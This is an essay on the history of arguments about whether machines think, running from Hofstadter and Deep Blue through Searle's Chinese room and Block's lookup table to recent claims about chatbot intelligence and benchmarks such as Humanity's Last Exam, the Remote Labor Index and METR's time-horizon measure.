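Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, made the best-known prediction that beating everyone at chess would take general intelligence. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that no program that only played chess would ever do it. A program that could, he thought, would be as temperamental as a person, and might answer a request for a game with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

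Deep Blue disproved Hofstadter's prediction. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis, already called it "thoroughly disproved" after the 1996 match, which Kasparov won. Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Yet he thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, and Deep Blue could not step back from anything. Kasparov's defeat a year later weakened the example, though Davis had written that his point would still hold if chess programs improved.

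Chatbots have since given further evidence against the prediction, because they have a very wide range of abilities without playing champion chess. They can discuss poetry or chess for as long as anyone likes, but the best of them play chess like strong club players, far below a specialised program on a phone that has no general abilities.

Hofstadter quickly conceded that he had been wrong about chess. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in 1996, adding that he now realised it didn't. He did not think less of Kasparov, but said a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Years later he was still unimpressed. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He had wanted to know how people play chess, and he learned nothing about that from Deep Blue.

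Language models changed Hofstadter's mind. According to the blog post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he had strongly criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, although he had been privately worried since at least 2014. In a 2023 interview with Kim (*Doug Hofstadter*), he explained the change by describing a program he had written as a student in the 1960s. It built grammatical sentences by choosing words at random, and he had decided that its words meant nothing because they did not track anything in the world. He thinks words do have meaning when a system uses them in a way that matches the world consistently over a long time.

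Hofstadter said that chatbots were now doing this to a great extent, even though ChatGPT had recently offered him a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (for n = 1 the number is 4). He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knows how far down it we are. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* quotes him as saying he felt his "belief systems" were collapsing.

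The steps from meaning to ideas to consciousness are the weak part of this argument, because each can be disputed. But his criterion for meaning is the same one he used against his own program sixty years ago.

### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), noticed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as play good draughts, critics said it wasn't thinking. This tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it is now called the AI effect.

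The usual slogan for this is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Larry Tesler, a computer scientist known for his work on text editors, says in *CV* that this is a misquotation. In about 1970 he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is about the name of a research field, whereas Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its intelligence, and so have to find another word for whatever a machine or an animal turns out to be able to do.

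A few days after Deep Blue's win, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, defended the machines in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997). The year before, he had told his students that such a win was many years away. He did not think Deep Blue was intelligent, because it knew one tiny subject and could not even talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the popular argument that it could not be intelligent because it searched "blindly". The steps a neuron takes look blind too, and any real explanation of intelligence, he wrote, has to explain it by smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent.

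When people told him that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second, he asked how they knew, since grandmasters are unaware of most of what their brains do. A grandmaster's skill might come largely from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. The right one "just occurs" to the grandmaster, and people call it insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, people could read the list and would call it a trick. On this view, the AI effect will follow every success in AI, because somebody will always be able to see how the program works.

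McDermott ended by writing that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison to argue that chess doesn't need thought. They agreed on the facts about the machine but disagreed about whether "thinking" is more like "flying" or "flapping".

There is also a good case that the critics were right to change their minds. The belief that chess requires general intelligence came from looking at people. Someone who plays chess very well can also hold a conversation, recognise a chess piece and learn a new game, so skill at chess is decent evidence of other abilities in people. Deep Blue played chess very well but could do none of these other things. After that, it made sense to stop treating chess as evidence of general ability in machines, just as nobody treats a pocket calculator's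 speed at long division as a sign of genius.

A critic's earlier statements help show whether he has moved the goalposts. Someone who names a test, then names another once a machine passes it, has moved them unless he admits that the first test was a mistake, as Hofstadter did. People were complaining about brute force in chess before Deep Blue's win in 1997. McCarthy did so in 1989, and *The Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence Research*, from 1991, describes AI researchers as unappreciative of computer chess, partly because brute force worked.

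The field's defenders also made bad arguments. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day. AI researchers then arranged for him to play one and were delighted when he lost. But as Ensmenger notes, Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player, and his loss had no bearing on his criticism.

For chess, then, the critics seem to me mostly vindicated.

 Conversation is a harder case, because a judge can raise any subject, so a machine cannot pass on one narrow skill.

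### The Chinese room and the table of replies

The main arguments that passing the Turing test would not prove thought date from 1980 and 1981, when no program was close to passing, so they were not invented to dismiss a program that had passed.

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them, and he follows an English rule book that tells him, purely from the shapes of the characters, which characters to copy out and pass back. The rules are so good that people outside take the answers for those of a native speaker, but Searle still understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program also only follows rules about the shapes of symbols, so running a program, however good its answers, cannot be enough for understanding.

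The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room. He does the job of the processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese. On this view, the whole system, including the rules and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then hold two systems, one that speaks English and one that speaks Chinese, and that the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the other system fails to understand it.

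This reply belongs to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and how it interacts with other states. On this view, it doesn't matter whether neurons, chips or a man with a rule book carry out the process. Functionalists also suspect that Searle's story persuades people because they imagine a small book and a few slips of paper. GPT-3 does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token it writes, so a man in the room doing one multiplication a second would need about 5,500 years per token. Intuitions about whether such a system understands anything are probably unreliable, though Searle would say that doing the same thing for longer doesn't turn it into understanding.

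Ned Block, then a philosopher at MIT, argued against the idea that sensible answers are all there is to intelligence. A typed conversation of limited length can go in only a finite number of ways. Block imagined programmers writing down a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far and types the stored reply. It would pass any test of that length, but it has no more intelligence than a jukebox, since the programmers did all the thinking in advance. Whether something is intelligent therefore depends partly on how it produces its answers.

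Nobody could build such a table. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, so a judge could type roughly 2^300, or 10^90, sensible messages of 300 characters. The visible universe has about 10^80 atoms. Block knew the table was impossible but thought this didn't matter, because he only needed to show that good answers and intelligence are not the same thing.

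He did show that, and I think most philosophers agree, but the size of the table still matters for judging real machines.

GPT-3's parameters could store only a tiny share of 10^90 replies, so a language model has to work out most of its replies instead of looking them up. Good answers in a long conversation are therefore strong evidence that a system isn't using a table of replies, though they don't settle how it does produce them. Block's argument also doesn't refute functionalism, since a table and a mind that give the same answers are organised quite differently inside.

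### The dispute over chatbots

Ben Bergen thinks the Turing test now measures humanlikeness, because GPT-4.5 passed partly by making mistakes as people do. He told UC San Diego that such traits "aren't the kinds of math and logic problem-solving intelligence" he thinks Turing imagined. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that Jones and Bergen warn against taking a pass as proof of human intelligence or consciousness.

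Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (a linguist, not the Bergen of the Turing tests) and David Danks drew a much bolder conclusion in Nature in early 2026, arguing that language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they looked for breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning real skill in each. They did not require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike way of working or better-than-human ability, since no individual person would meet all of these requirements.

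They then sorted the evidence into three levels. The first is basic literacy and the ability to hold a conversation, roughly what a Turing test shows. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They judged that the models of the time had reached the first two. People credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, they argued, and without first examining how the other person's mind works.

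Philosophers objected within hours in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The article starts by defining artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Daniel Story pointed out that this definition is itself built around humans, and that controlling a body is one of the things humans do. Will Conner objected that the article hardly argues for its claim that intelligence doesn't need goals of one's own. The article compares a chatbot with the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered when somebody asked.

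Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, returned to Block's table. He wrote that people are right to infer intelligence from another person's answers because they know the answers come from a human brain much like their own. They don't know this about a machine. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not in a shop where many people have worked hard to make things that only look like fruit.

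This is a good reply to the charge of bias, since where an answer comes from is relevant evidence, but it doesn't show that chatbots lack intelligence. Maudlin also wrote that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His argument supports caution about machines that give humanlike answers for unknown reasons. But the article's strongest evidence is about solving new and difficult problems, which takes more than sounding like a person who could.

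The disagreement is still between Turing, who judged machines by their answers, and Searle and Block, who also wanted to know what produces those answers. Better test scores alone won't settle it. Leon Bergen himself says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

### Benchmarks that claim too much

People who build AI systems have mostly left this argument to philosophers and asked what a score shows about a system's usefulness. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2021) took the title of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold odd collections, and at the end he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and walks outside.

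Raji and colleagues thought that researchers treated ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, like that museum. Both are useful for comparing programs on particular tasks, but researchers took higher scores as progress towards vision or language understanding in general. Raji and colleagues argued that no fixed set of examples can represent a general ability, and that the contents of these benchmarks depended a lot on convenience. ImageNet's many breeds of dog are an example. They wanted researchers to state the specific task each benchmark measures, and to study a system's errors as well as its score.

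Many later designers responded by making tests harder. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) note in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models score above 90% on popular benchmarks, which makes the models hard to tell apart. They present a replacement for those benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird. The organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer. University of Sydney (2026) says the exam probes the limits of what AI "cannot do".

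This turns Tesler's joke into a method, since the exam consists of questions that machines couldn't yet answer. That is a sensible way to build a test that lasts, but the selection produced the low early scores, so they were weak evidence of how far models were from expert knowledge in general. The exam's name is also an overstatement, because a person can do very useful work without knowing anything about hummingbird tendons.

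### Paid work and long tasks

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, such as designs, animations and data analysis. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. It gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer did. People then compare the two results, and the score is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

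METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on many tasks, most of them in software, and has the model try the same tasks. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^b)

The time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a task in place of the opponent. If the horizon is 27 hours and b is 1 (a value chosen for easy arithmetic), the model completes 90% of tasks that take a person three hours and 80% of those that take 6 hours 45 minutes.

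METR put the best time horizon at about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. That is a doubling about every four months, and METR estimates that the recent rate is faster, about every 3.6 months.

Both measures avoid the mistake people made with chess, which was to assume that doing the task well required a deep mind. A client who wants an animated logo gets one even if the agent made it by brute force. If a model scored 100% on the Remote Labor Index, Searle could still say that it understood nothing, but this would not change what the score meant.

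Like the Turing test, the Remote Labor Index depends on human judges, though its judges assess finished work instead of a few minutes of chat. Its projects are also limited to work that a client can describe in writing and hand to a stranger. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of all jobs, or even of all remote ones. Most employees also have to find out what their colleagues need and decide what is worth doing, which a set of finished projects doesn't test.

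People easily misread the time horizon too. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks that would take a person 27 hours, so it isn't reliable at that length. It also doesn't necessarily work alone for 27 hours, since it may finish much sooner than a person would. METR's measure is also getting harder to maintain as models improve. To test a model with a horizon of several weeks, METR would need many tasks that take skilled people weeks, and would have to pay people to do them. Tasks of that length seldom have a single answer that a program can check.
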